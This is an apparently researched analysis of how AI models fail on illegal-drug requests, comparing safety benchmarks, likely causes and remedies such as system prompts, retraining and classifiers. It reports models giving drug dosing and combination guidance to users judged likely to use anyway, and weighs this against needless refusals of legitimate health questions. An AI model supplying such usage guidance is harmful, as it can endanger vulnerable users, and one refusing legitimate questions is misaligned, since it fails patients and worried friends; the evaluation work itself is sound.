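| DeepSeek R1 | 0.48 | 0.59 | System and operational, 0.28 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0.40 | 0.49 | System and operational, 0.30 |

The area that includes drugs scored above the average for every model. That is mild evidence against the idea that all developers neglect drugs, but the area's score is itself an average and could hide a low score on drugs. If the area held ten equally weighted groups, GPT-5 could score 0.5 on drugs and 1.0 on everything else and still reach 0.95. Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 scored low in every broad area, so a poor drug score would not mean that drugs were a special problem for them.

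Stanford AIMS's *AIR-Bench 2024* page now covers 66 models and marks the benchmark as saturated, so the newest models may be hard to tell apart on it, even though the 2025 models' scores varied widely. The benchmark's maintainers have released the models' answers, and anyone with access to them can calculate a drug score for each model and compare it with the model's scores in the other 44 categories. This would be the easiest way to extend the check beyond OpenAI and Anthropic.

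In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) tested models from ten developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, in May and June 2025. Contreras works for Aymara, the company that sells the testing tool. The tool generated 25 adversarial prompts for each of ten policies and graded the answers as safe or unsafe. Contreras removed 24 prompts that the tool had graded inconsistently, which left 4,520 answers. A human reviewer checked 226 of them and agreed with the tool's grades 93% of the time.

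| Domain | Average share of safe answers | Range across the 20 models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Misinformation | 95.7% | 77.3% to 100% |
| Malicious use | 91.8% | 68.0% to 100% |
| Hate speech and bias | 91.1% | 68.2% to 100% |
| Illegal activities, including drugs | 84.6% | 52.0% to 100% |
| Self-harm | 79.5% | 50.0% to 100% |
| Copyright violation | 76.6% | 27.3% to 100% |
| Child and animal abuse | 75.0% | 43.5% to 95.7% |
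| Sexually explicit content | 60.0% | 8.7% to 100% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8% | 20.0% to 90.0% |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3% | 9.1% to 45.5% |

Illegal activities came fourth of ten. But the policy names drug manufacturing alongside weapons, hacking, terrorism and financial crime, so perhaps five of the 25 prompts concerned drugs. Manufacturing requests are also the easiest drug requests for models to classify as harmful. Advice on taking a drug might fall under the policy on professional advice, which allows medical advice with a clear disclaimer. A model could then pass by including a disclaimer, even if Anthropic would count the same answer as a failure.

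Developers' system cards are a good place to look for results on newer models. A useful card would include a separate failure rate for drugs, because a broad label such as "illicit behavior" may also cover fraud or weapons. It would also include a note on whether advice on safer use counts as a failure. Yuan and colleagues, for example, found additional unsafe answers about illicit activity, but these may not have concerned drugs.

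### How drugs compare with other weak categories

Models also do badly in several other categories, and in some tests they do much worse than on drugs. In Contreras's results, the average model gave an unsafe answer to three-quarters of the prompts about privacy and impersonation. The rate is high partly because Contreras's strict policy counts writing in the voice of a public figure as a violation, whereas developers may regard it as satire. Models can also handle violence badly, although it is a much older concern than drugs. *ChatGPT, Meta AI, and Gemini help plan violence, report says* (2026) describes a test by CNN and the same campaign group, in which researchers posing as 13-year-old boys asked ten chatbots about violent crimes. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Repeating that test with drug questions would be particularly valuable because it would compare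 ten products under the same conditions.

Abuse aimed at disabled people is another suspected weak spot. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 models with downloadable weights on four existing benchmarks, collecting about 7.1 million answers. Two of the audited models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, also sorted each answer into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models protect disabled people less well than prominent racial and religious groups.

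The paper's own figures clearly show a particular weakness on disability in only one model. Airavata-7B, a small Indian model, complied with 8.99% of hateful prompts about people with mental disabilities, and its next-highest rate for any group was 5.66%. No other model had its highest rate for mental disability alone, and none had it for physical disability. DeepSeek-R1-7B complied least often with prompts about mental disability (0.05%) and most often with prompts about Jewish people (0.59%). There is therefore less evidence that models are generally weak on disability than that they are generally weak on drugs.

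The audit has no drug category, but two of its results are useful to anyone testing how models handle drug prompts. The correlation between a model's tendency to refuse harmless prompts and its tendency to comply with harmful ones was −0.03, so knowing one is almost no help in predicting the other. On one benchmark, Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B had rates of 0.80% and 0.16%. A developer that finds a weak drug score therefore can't assume that its model is just permissive in general, and a model that often refuses harmless prompts may still fail on drugs.

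The two judges grading the answers agreed closely on which were needless refusals, with a correlation of 0.99 across models, but the correlation for harmful compliance was only 0.36. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. They disagreed most over answers that gave indirect help or opened with a safety warning, and many of Claude's drug failures take these forms. A comparison between developers should therefore use at least two graders for drugs, with specialists to settle disagreements.

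Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed 50 disagreements between the two judges by hand to see which judge was better. They report that the human reviewer agreed with one judge in 47 cases and the other in 41. Both counts can't be right if the judges gave different labels in all 50 cases, so the check doesn't show which harmful compliance rate to believe.

These results suggest that drugs are often a weak category but not usually the worst. The evidence of weakness is strongest for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 series, which gave harmful answers to 31% to 54% of the campaign group's drug prompts. It is much weaker for Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, because the broad tests mix drugs with other harms. None of these comparisons shows the sharp difference between drugs and nearly everything else that Anthropic found in Mythos Preview. Drug questions may be harder for models in general, which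 could explain part of that difference, but Opus 4.6 failed on less than 5% of the same requests, so a model can do far better.

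## How to find out why drug requests fail more often

Models tend to do worse on drug requests than on most other harmful requests, and Claude Mythos Preview failed on them more than five times as often as Claude Opus 4.6. An explanation has to account for both facts. Drug law and the grading rubric may help explain why drugs are a hard subject. But they were the same for both Claude models, as were the requests and the grader, so they can't fully explain why one did so much worse.

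The plausible causes are an unclear rule about what to answer, poor training examples, pressure to refuse less, real differences in law and medical use, and a rubric that marks reasonable answers as failures. Several may apply at once, and much of the published evidence fits more than one.

### An unclear boundary between harm reduction and enablement

Harm reduction tries to make drug use less dangerous for people who will use drugs anyway. The HIV information service aidsmap stresses in its guide *Harm reduction* that people don't have to stop using drugs to get this support. Typical services include sterile needles, take-home naloxone, and treatment with medicines such as methadone. *What Is Harm Reduction?*, from IAPAC, an association of HIV care providers, measures success by people's well-being and not necessarily by whether they stop using drugs.

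The public health case for some of these services is strong. Needle programs reduce the spread of HIV and hepatitis, and the International AIDS Society's *Harm reduction & HIV* calls them life-saving and cost-effective. But a chatbot can offer only information, which can make drug use easier as well as safer, and an answer that mainly makes it easier is enablement.

Three requests show how harm reduction can gradually become enablement. In the first, a user's friend has taken a drug and won't wake up. The model should immediately say to call an ambulance, give naloxone if there is any, and stay with the friend. Hardly anyone would call that enablement. In the second, a user asks whether a party drug is dangerous with an antidepressant. A clear warning helps, but if the user then asks how to take both with less risk, a full answer would be instructions for combining them. In the third, a user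 wants a plan for taking drugs over the weekend, with amounts and times. The plan might prevent an overdose, but it might also persuade a hesitant person that the weekend will be safe.

In June, Anthropic (2026) added a rule about this to the default system prompt for Claude Fable 5. Under the rule, the model should decline to give specific guidance on doses, timing, ways of taking a drug and combinations, even when the user presents the request as preemptive harm reduction. The model may still give information that could save a life in the moment. This settles how the model should handle the first and third requests. The second remains unclear, because a useful warning about a combination must include some detail about it.

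OpenAI has a similar rule. Under the training method that Yuan and colleagues describe, a model may discuss a restricted subject in general terms but must leave out operational detail. Neither rule specifies how much detail a warning may contain.

Anthropic trains its models to follow its constitution but bases its harmful-request test on its usage policy, which lists prohibited uses. If the two documents imply different answers to the same drug question, a model could follow the constitution and fail the test.

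#### Whether the user will go ahead anyway

Anthropic says Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 were treating drug usage guidance as harm reduction when they gave it to people they judged would use drugs anyway. The company says harm reduction is particularly hard to distinguish from enablement when the topic is drugs.

The models' reasoning can be written as a comparison of expected harms. Let *p* be the chance that the person takes the drug if the model declines, and *q* the chance if it answers. Let *h*₀ be the expected harm from taking the drug without the answer, and *h*₁ the expected harm with it. Answering reduces total harm when

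*q* × *h*₁ < *p* × *h*₀

If the person is certain to go ahead either way, *p* and *q* are both 1, and any answer that makes use safer is worth giving. But if the answer raises the chance of use from 60% to 80%, it has to cut the harm from use by a quarter to break even. The model can estimate *p* only from the conversation, and a user can falsely claim to have already decided. The model may also be wrong about *h*₁, because a mistake about a dose can make use more dangerous than it would be without advice.

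#### Who asks, and what refusals cost them

*Use of Generative AI for Substance-Related Information Among Young Adults* (Triguero Roura and Mauro, 2026) surveyed 995 US adults aged 18 to 29 in April 2026 and found that 32.3% had used a chatbot for information related to substance use. Of those 321 people, 92.8% had asked about consequences such as risks, 48.6% about the substances themselves (including dosage), and 34.9% about addiction and related topics. About half asked at least monthly.

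The respondents came from an online panel, so the survey may overstate chatbot use among young adults in general. It also didn't record what the chatbots answered or what people did next. Still, it suggests that many users want to know about the dangers, and a model that refuses anything mentioning an illegal drug would turn them away. Triguero Roura and Mauro think anonymity is part of the appeal. Someone who fears judgment or arrest may be unwilling to ask a doctor the same question.

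Researchers who work on drug health tend to see a refusal as a missed chance to prevent harm. Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025), who see giving harm-reduction information as the task, built *HRIPBench* to test how well models do it. They reasoned that models with decent medical knowledge might meet the needs of people who use drugs, and few researchers had tested whether they do. The argument is reasonable, but the best evidence for harm reduction comes from services such as needle exchanges, where staff meet the person and hand over something of known quality. That evidence is stronger support for the aim of harm reduction than for any particular chatbot answer.

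Other tests use questions that are further from the line between acceptable and harmful requests. PsyPost describes a study at Florida Atlantic University that checked a chatbot's answers to fourteen common questions about diagnosing, treating and recovering from addiction. A model can answer all of these well and still mishandle a question from someone who is about to take a drug.

People who want firmer refusals can point to cases where a chatbot's drug advice may have contributed to a death. Triguero Roura and Mauro cite a news report about a California teenager who relied on ChatGPT for drug advice and died of an overdose. A chatbot can't verify the user's age, what the pills contain or whether the user is already intoxicated. The survey respondents also trusted chatbots slightly more on substance use than in general (3.66 against 3.51 on a five-point scale), so a mistake stated confidently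 could do serious harm.

#### Whether the boundary explains the failures

The best evidence for this cause is that Anthropic's June rule significantly improved Fable 5's drug results on claude.ai. Fable 5 could follow the rule once it was stated, so it could probably already recognize the requests. But almost any instruction to be stricter about drugs would have reduced failures, whatever caused them.

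Other topics also have this problem. Mythos Preview gave guidance on electrolytes to a user who wanted to keep a friend with bulimia safe, while Mythos 5 more often declined such requests. Mythos 5 also suggested substitutes for self-harm, a practice that Anthropic calls clinically contested. In both areas, advice meant to reduce harm can end up supporting it. Yet in April, Mythos Preview failed on only 1.80% of single requests about disordered eating, compared with more than 25% of drug requests. So an unclear boundary doesn't always produce a high failure rate. Either the boundary is much less clear for drugs, or something else makes failures more common.

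A tester can measure how unclear it is. Several specialists decide separately, from the developer's written policy, whether each of 100 drug answers is acceptable, and then do the same for 100 answers about fraud. Their agreement can be corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of answers on which two specialists agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each accepts half the answers, *P*ₑ is 50%. Agreement on 95% of fraud answers then gives a kappa of 0.90, while agreement on 70% of drug answers gives only 0.40. The specialists could repeat the exercise with OpenAI's Model Spec (its public rules for model behavior) and with Anthropic's usage policy and constitution to see which document gives the clearest guidance.

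The tester should then check which requests the model fails on. If the boundary is the cause, most failures should be on requests where the specialists disagreed. If the model fails just as often on requests where they all agreed, the cause is something else.

### Thin or inconsistent training examples

A developer can have a clear policy and still train a model badly on it. The training set may contain few drug requests, or only obvious ones about making and selling drugs. It may also contain contradictory answers, because annotators read the policy differently.

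The effect of contradictory examples depends on the training method. Suppose the assistant declines to give details in 70% of the examples for one kind of drug question and supplies them in the other 30%. A model that learns by imitation will tend to supply details about 30% of the time. Reinforcement learning pushes the model toward whichever answer scores higher, so it might learn to decline almost always. But if annotators were more lenient when the user sounded worried or experienced, the model may learn to supply details to users who sound that way.

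The evidence for this cause is circumstantial. Anthropic added a drug category to its tests only in April, and a developer that doesn't measure a category has less reason to collect examples for it. Al Hasan and Biswas report uneven protection between demographic groups and suggest a similar explanation, that safety data concentrate on the harms that get the most public attention. They acknowledge that they can't verify this from the models' behavior.

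Opus 4.6 is evidence against the idea that neglect alone causes the failures, because it was released before the drug category existed yet failed on less than 5% of the requests. Opus 4.8 improved on drug synthesis and high-risk dosing but kept giving usage guidance. More training examples of clear cases could produce that pattern by improving the model's responses to those cases without changing its responses to unclear ones.

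A second clue is the effect of reasoning before answering. In April, Mythos Preview's overall failure rate was 0.98 points higher with reasoning than without. On the harder set, which had no drug requests, the difference was only 0.27 points. If drug requests account for the rest of the increase and make up a sixteenth of the standard test, reasoning raised their failure rate by about 11 points. This estimate is rough, because the harder set was in English only and differed in other ways. Perhaps the model concluded while reasoning that the user would go ahead anyway. That would suggest a mistaken argument more than a lack of examples, since time to think about the policy might have helped if the model had simply seen too few.

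The developer can test this cause directly, because it has the training data. It would first count the drug examples in each subtopic and have specialists relabel a sample without seeing the original labels. It would then train four versions of the model:

| | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original number of drug examples | Version A | Version B |
| Three times as many | Version C | Version D |

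If B does much better than A, inconsistent labels were a cause. If C does much better than A, there were too few examples. If neither helps much but D does, the model needed both more examples and better ones. All four versions should have the same total number of examples, so that longer training can't explain an improvement on drugs.

### Pressure against over-refusal

Developers also train models not to refuse legitimate requests, and this training may have weakened refusals where harmful and legitimate requests look most alike. The April results fit this explanation well. The Sonnet 4.6 drug rate below is the earlier estimate because Anthropic published no figure for it.

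| Model | Legitimate requests refused | Drug requests failed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.71% | Under 5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.41% | About 12% to 17% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.06% | Over 25% |

The less often a model refused, the more often it failed on drug requests. With only three models, though, this order would occur by chance one time in six.

General pressure to refuse less can weaken refusals of harmful drug requests while barely affecting other categories, which would fit the finding that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 did almost equally well apart from drugs. A simple model shows how. Suppose a language model gives each request a risk score and refuses when the score passes a threshold. Scores average 0 for legitimate requests, 4.2 for harmful drug requests and 6 for other harmful requests, and each group follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. These numbers are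 invented, except that the two thresholds below produce the over-refusal rates of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

| Threshold | Legitimate requests refused | Drug requests failed | Other harmful requests failed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.45 | 0.71% | 4% | 0.02% |
| 3.24 | 0.06% | 17% | 0.3% |

Raising the threshold quadruples drug failures but barely changes other failures, because many harmful drug requests score only slightly above the original threshold. A single change in caution could therefore produce most of a gap that seems specific to drugs.

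There is some evidence that such a general level of caution exists. Anthropic gives both error rates for each of seven languages in its April card. Across the languages, the correlation between over-refusal rate and harmless response rate is 0.78 for Opus 4.6 and 0.93 for Sonnet 4.6. Differences in training between models can't explain these correlations, because each model has the same weights in every language. Translation might explain them, if requests of both kinds sound more threatening in some languages than in others.

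#### What FORTRESS adds

In *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, looked for the same trade-off across developers. They wrote 500 adversarial requests about weapons, political violence and crime, and paired each with a harmless request on a similar subject. For each adversarial request, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a dangerous answer would contain. Three language models answered these questions, and the majority answer counted. The risk score is the average share of questions answered "yes", so it measures how much dangerous content a model supplied and is not a failure rate.

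| Model | Risk score (out of 100) | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.80% |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.65 | 5.00% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.98 | 1.20% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.41 | 2.40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.60% |

The abstract gives DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate as 0.06%, but the detailed results support 0.60%, or three of the 500 requests.

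Knight and colleagues tested 26 models and found that those that refused more harmless requests usually had lower risk scores. The exceptions included Claude Opus 4, which was fairly low on both measures, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was relatively high on both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused far fewer harmless requests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had a much higher risk score. The next generation of Claude models regained much of the lost safety without refusing as many harmless requests as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

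This is only indirect evidence about drugs. FORTRESS has no drug category, and its requests are written to trick the model, whereas many of the drug failures came from plain questions. Models from different developers also differ in many ways besides their pressure against refusal. A company that invests little in safety training may produce a model that refuses few requests of any kind, and the two scores would then be related even if neither affected the other.

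Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between how often their 21 models refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones. A model can have a low over-refusal rate without a high rate of harmful compliance. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B refused nearly the same share of harmless prompts (0.13% and 0.17%), but DeepSeek complied with 15.69% of the harmful prompts and Qwen with none.

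Claude Opus 4.8 is the best counterexample within the Claude series. Its failure rate on drug requests was about 10 percentage points lower than Opus 4.7's on the API, yet it refused 0.36% of legitimate requests, compared with 0.31% for Opus 4.7, a difference within the margin of error. Even if drug questions made up only a sixteenth of the legitimate requests and accounted for the whole difference, Opus 4.8 would refuse fewer than one more in every hundred of them than Opus 4.7.

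#### The missing number

The over-refusal rates cover all 16 categories together, so they don't show how often a model refuses legitimate questions about drugs. Opus 4.6 could have refused anywhere from 0% of the legitimate drug requests, if none of its needless refusals concerned drugs, to about 11% (16 × 0.71%), if all of them did. For Mythos Preview, the maximum is about 1%.

If Opus 4.6 refused 11% of legitimate drug questions, it kept its drug failure rate low at the expense of patients and worried friends, many of whom it turned away. If it refused almost none, it could distinguish legitimate requests from harmful ones, and Mythos Preview had lost that ability, which is separate from caution. Publishing a single over-refusal rate for the drug category would do much to settle which explanation is right.

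A developer can also train several versions of a model that differ only in how heavily training penalizes needless refusals. If this penalty contributes to drug failures, they should rise steadily as it increases, and faster than failures in categories where harmful requests are easy to recognize. Another test, which needs no extra training, uses the snapshots that developers save during training. If drug failures rise as over-refusal falls, the penalty is a likely cause, though other things also change between snapshots.

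### Differences in law, medical use and public availability

A model often can't tell from a drug question whether the activity is legal. Cannabis is sold openly in some places and banned in others. Methadone and buprenorphine treat opioid dependence, but selling them on the street is illegal. Users seldom mention where they live or whether they have a prescription, and the right answer may depend on both. Such facts matter much less when someone asks for help forging a document or planning an attack.

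The public availability of drug information further complicates the decision. Health services publish advice on drug risks, and 92.8% of the chatbot users in Triguero Roura and Mauro's survey had also searched Google for information related to substance use. A model might reasonably give an answer that adds little to what the user could quickly find elsewhere. FORTRESS accounts for this by using grading questions that target help beyond what is easily available from other sources. A rubric based only on whether an answer contains usage guidance would fail the answer even if the same guidance were published elsewhere.

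Legal and medical differences are a weak explanation for the Claude results because they were the same for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. They can make many requests borderline and so enlarge the effect of another change between the models. Mythos Preview also did about equally well in every language. If it had been adjusting its answers to local drug law, we might expect larger differences between languages, although language is a poor guide to country.

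To test whether missing facts about law and medicine cause the failures, the tester writes groups of requests that differ in one fact. One request asks about a controlled medicine without context. Others add that the user has a prescription, lives where the drug is legal, or has bought it illegally. Another asks the same question about alcohol or an over-the-counter medicine with similar dangers. If missing facts are the cause, failures should drop sharply once the request supplies them. If the model gives risky guidance just as often when the user says they bought the drug illegally, uncertainty about the law isn't the reason.

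The grader should also score legality and medical accuracy separately, so that a tester can distinguish an answer that is medically sound but legally inappropriate from one that is wrong. *Agentic AI for Substance Use Education* (2026) uses a similar method. Its five experts wrote 50 questions, dropped near-duplicates to leave 30, and asked two follow-ups to each. Two of the experts then independently rated all 90 answers for factual accuracy, citations, coherence and regulatory appropriateness.

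### Rubrics that fail defensible answers

Finally, some of the failures may be good answers by another standard. *Lived Experience Not Found* (2024) studies how models advise people on side effects of psychiatric medicines. Its rubric rewards harm-reduction advice that is practical and specific, has clear steps and leaves little room for risky interpretation. Those requirements are sensible for a patient with a prescription, but an answer about an illegal drug would be more likely to fail a developer's safety test if it had the same qualities.

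Some health researchers favor less detail. *ClinAlign* (2026), which uses clinicians' preferences to train medical models, recommends that harm-reduction answers avoid actionable details that make misuse easier and emphasize the warning signs of overdose and withdrawal. This is close to Anthropic's June rule, so a strict rubric doesn't necessarily conflict with medical opinion.

Rubrics can also be too lenient. In an example from *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), a user asks where to buy party drugs. The model refuses and offers facts about the drugs and their risks, and the grader labels the answer safe because it doesn't help with the purchase. That label seems right, but a grader that checked only for help with the purchase would also pass an answer that refused to name a seller and then explained in detail how to take the drug. Fable 5.1 often failed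 in much this way.

Strict grading probably explains some of the reported failures, since Anthropic calls its own single-turn grading deliberately conservative. It can't explain all of them, because part of Opus 4.8's improvement was in withholding information about synthesis and high-risk dosing, which few harm-reduction specialists would want a chatbot to give to strangers. Strict grading also can't by itself explain why the models scored differently, since every model in a comparison was graded with the same rubric. However, one model may have lost more points than another for answers that specialists disagree about.

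Regrading saved answers would show how much the failure rate depends on the rubric. Specialists in drug health and in misuse would grade the same answers without knowing which model wrote them or how the original grader scored them. Suppose a model fails on 50 of 200 drug requests, and the specialists consider 30 of those answers defensible. The failure rate drops from 25% to 10%. They should also check the 150 answers that passed. If six are harmful, the rate rises to 13%. Doing this for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would show whether the difference between the models remains under a different rubric.

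This test comes first because it needs no retraining or new requests, and it determines how large a gap the other causes have to explain. If most of the failures are defensible, the disagreement is about policy, and retraining would only move the model from one reasonable position to another. If most are harmful by both standards, the developer can then check the drug over-refusal rate and the training labels.

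## How to close the gap without refusing legitimate questions

If regrading shows that many of the failures are harmful by any reasonable standard, the developer can rewrite the model's instructions, retrain it, or add a filter around it.

| Remedy | What it changes | When it takes effect | Whom it covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The instructions the model receives | At once, without training | Users of products that include the prompt | More refusals of legitimate requests |
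| Retraining | The model's weights | Usually with the next model | Everyone who uses that model | A training run, and possible side effects in other categories |
| Classifier | Which requests or answers get through | After the developer builds and tunes it | Everyone who uses the hosted model | Blocks on legitimate users who ask about the same topic |

### Rewriting the system prompt

Anthropic tried the fastest remedy for Fable 5 by adding the June rule, under which the model should decline to give specific guidance on drug use but still give information that could save a life. The change significantly improved the model's behavior in single-turn tests on claude.ai, but Anthropic gives no drug score from before or after it.

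The missing number can't be calculated from the overall scores, because Anthropic ran Fable 5's claude.ai test with both the system prompt and the product's classifiers active.

Anthropic reworded the instruction for Fable 5.1. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) reprints the new paragraph, which explicitly allows warnings about dangerous interactions, signs of overdose and advice on when to get help. It still rules out specific protocols for taking drugs, and it lets the model refer users to three outside harm-reduction sites. The new wording makes clear that if someone asks about taking a party drug with an antidepressant, the model can warn that the two are dangerous together but shouldn't explain how to take both.

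If Anthropic retested Fable 5 with the newer prompt in September, the new wording on drugs could explain much of the improvement in its claude.ai score since July. Anthropic doesn't say what caused the improvement, but a better filter is unlikely because the September test left out the production classifiers.

#### What the prompt costs

Opus 4.8 gives a cleaner comparison because Anthropic tested it in both settings without the extra safeguards. Its harmless response rate was 97.98% on the API and 99.17% on claude.ai, and its over-refusal rates were 0.36% and 0.49%, respectively. The prompt therefore cut harmful responses by about 59% and raised needless refusals by about a third.

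The same calculation for other models shows how much the cost varies. The figures are differences between the API and claude.ai, in percentage points.

| Model | Fall in failure rate | Rise in over-refusal rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.19 | 0.13 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Opus 5 | 2.20 | 0.38 |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.55 | 0.95 |
| Fable 5.1 | 4.86 | 0.34 |

If a harmful answer and a needless refusal are equally bad, the Opus 4.8 prompt is worth using when more than about 10% of a service's sensitive requests are harmful. For Sonnet 4.6, the share would have to be above 50%. A developer who considers a harmful answer ten times as bad as a needless refusal would find the prompts worth using at much lower shares. The Opus 5 figures are slightly less reliable than the others because its API score averages two reasoning modes, while its claude.ai score covers only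 one.

These rates combine all 16 categories, so the rise in refusals could be larger for legitimate drug questions. If the categories count equally and the whole rise for Opus 4.8 came from drugs, the prompt would make the model refuse about 2% more of the legitimate drug requests.

#### Why API users may miss the protection

A company that builds on the API writes its own system prompt or uses none, so it doesn't automatically get Anthropic's drug instruction. Anthropic encourages these developers to add comparable safeguards if their users may include minors, bad actors or people in distress. But that advice appears in its discussions of child safety and mental health, so someone building a travel or nightlife app could easily overlook it.

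Developers can copy the drug paragraph because Anthropic publishes the main prompts for its consumer apps. But Willison notes that those apps also add unpublished blocks for particular features, and that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork. A developer who copies the paragraph should therefore test it in their own product rather than assume the product will match claude.ai's score.

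Leaving the instruction out of the weights would let a clinic or needle exchange write a different rule for its own staff, who may need details that a general chatbot should withhold.

#### Where instructions stop working

A model may follow one instruction better than another. In Fable 5's mental health tests, the system prompt reduced suggestions of substitutes for self-harm but had less effect on answers that validated self-harm as a way of coping. Anthropic said it might need to address that behavior in training. For drugs, Anthropic said the prompt only partially mitigated the problem in Opus 5 but substantially mitigated it in Fable 5.1.

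A good prompt can also hide a decline in the model itself. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 on the API but almost exactly as well on claude.ai, so anyone who looked only at the consumer product would have missed the decline. In both May and June, Anthropic identified the line between harm reduction and enablement as something to address in future training. The September results suggest that training hadn't yet fixed the problem.

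### Retraining the model on the safety of its answers

Retraining a model changes its behavior for API users as well as consumers. OpenAI's safe-completion training, described by Yuan and colleagues, is the best-documented method that tries to avoid needless refusals. Under OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behavior, a model refused requests that sought advice on wrongdoing or closely resembled ones that did. Under the newer policy, the test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. If a user asks how car thieves work, the model can give a broad overview of well-known methods, but not instructions.

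To apply the method to drugs, the developer would write a policy that separates permitted information from details that make harm easier, train the model on answers that follow it, and then reward new answers by multiplying their helpfulness and safety scores. The result depends heavily on how the safety grader scores borderline answers, which fall between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed answer about using a drug scores 0.9 for helpfulness, and a general warning scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The warning gets a reward of 0.6, so the detailed answer gets a higher one if its safety score is above 0.67 (0.6/0.9). If the grader treats dosing detail as a minor violation and gives the detailed answer 0.8 for safety, the model would learn to supply that detail. If the grader gives it 0.3, the model would learn to warn instead. This method is good at producing partial answers, but Claude's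 drug failures often begin as partial answers and then go too far, so the developer needs to settle the policy before training on it.

#### What the controlled experiment found

Yuan and colleagues compared the new reward with refusal training by testing their two matched models on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. A grader model sorted the requests by apparent intent and scored the answers, rating the helpfulness of safe ones from 1 to 4.

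| Apparent intent | Safety of the new method | Helpfulness of its safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher |
| Dual-use | Better | Slightly higher |
| Malicious | Similar overall | More than 1 point higher |

Helpfulness improved most on malicious requests, which a refusal-trained model tends to refuse without adding anything else. The new model more often explained the danger or suggested a lawful alternative.

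The researchers also compared two released models, the older o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with the new method. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer on dual-use requests and 10 points safer on malicious ones. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the method.

The new method also made the remaining failures milder. In the controlled experiment, a grader rated the severity of the unsafe answers, and the ratings shifted from moderate and high harm toward low and negligible harm. Human reviewers found a similar pattern in answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behavior. The share they considered clearly unsafe fell by 33%, while the share they considered unsafe to any degree fell by about 23%.

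The released models differed more. On 620 biology requests, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, so serious failures fell by a larger proportion than the drop from 42.7% to 14.7%.

Severity matters because the failure rate alone can make an improvement look like a setback. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of drug requests before retraining, and 40% of those answers are serious. After retraining, it gives unsafe answers to 6% of requests, but only 15% of those are serious. The overall failure rate has risen, but the rate of serious failures has fallen from 2% to 0.9%. The same may be true of the controlled model, which had additional failures on malicious requests about illicit activity.

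#### Whether it works for drugs

Yuan and colleagues report no separate result for drugs. About 67% of their requests concerned illicit activity, a category that includes cybercrime, weapons and probably drugs. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work on ambiguous requests, but not that it would close the gap for drugs.

Drugs were GPT-5's worst theme in the test by Stamatis and colleagues, which is a reason to doubt the method. The result shows that a model trained this way can still handle drug questions badly. But the test was small and used a different standard of harm, so it doesn't show that the method failed.

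Claude Opus 4.8 is more direct evidence that a new model can handle drug requests better, since it scored about 10 points better than its predecessor with little change in over-refusal. Anthropic doesn't say which part of the training produced the gain. Later models did worse, so developers can't assume that an improvement will carry over to the next model and have to make the drug examples and tests part of every new training run.

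### Filtering requests and answers with classifiers

A classifier can work on the API as well as in consumer apps, and it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. The classifiers that Anthropic describes mostly cover dangers other than illegal drugs. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic lists protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, against cyberattacks, and against planted instructions. It also mentions steering responses in other areas of harm but doesn't name them. For Fable 5, Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and advanced AI development.

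None of these lists names illegal drugs, although the unspecified steering could include them. The biology filter might also catch some drug questions by accident. In August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Fable 5 still passed requests about toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Passing a drug question to Opus 5 wouldn't necessarily make the answer safer, because drugs were one of the main causes of Opus 5's low score.

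Developers who want a drug filter can build one or adapt an existing model. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, has a broad category for regulated substances, which a developer would need to adjust to fit their own policy.

The main difficulty is that harmful and legitimate drug questions use similar words. Suppose a service receives 10,000 drug-related requests, of which 500 are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would block 450 harmful requests and 475 legitimate ones. More than half of the requests it blocked would be legitimate, even though it would classify about 95% of all requests correctly.

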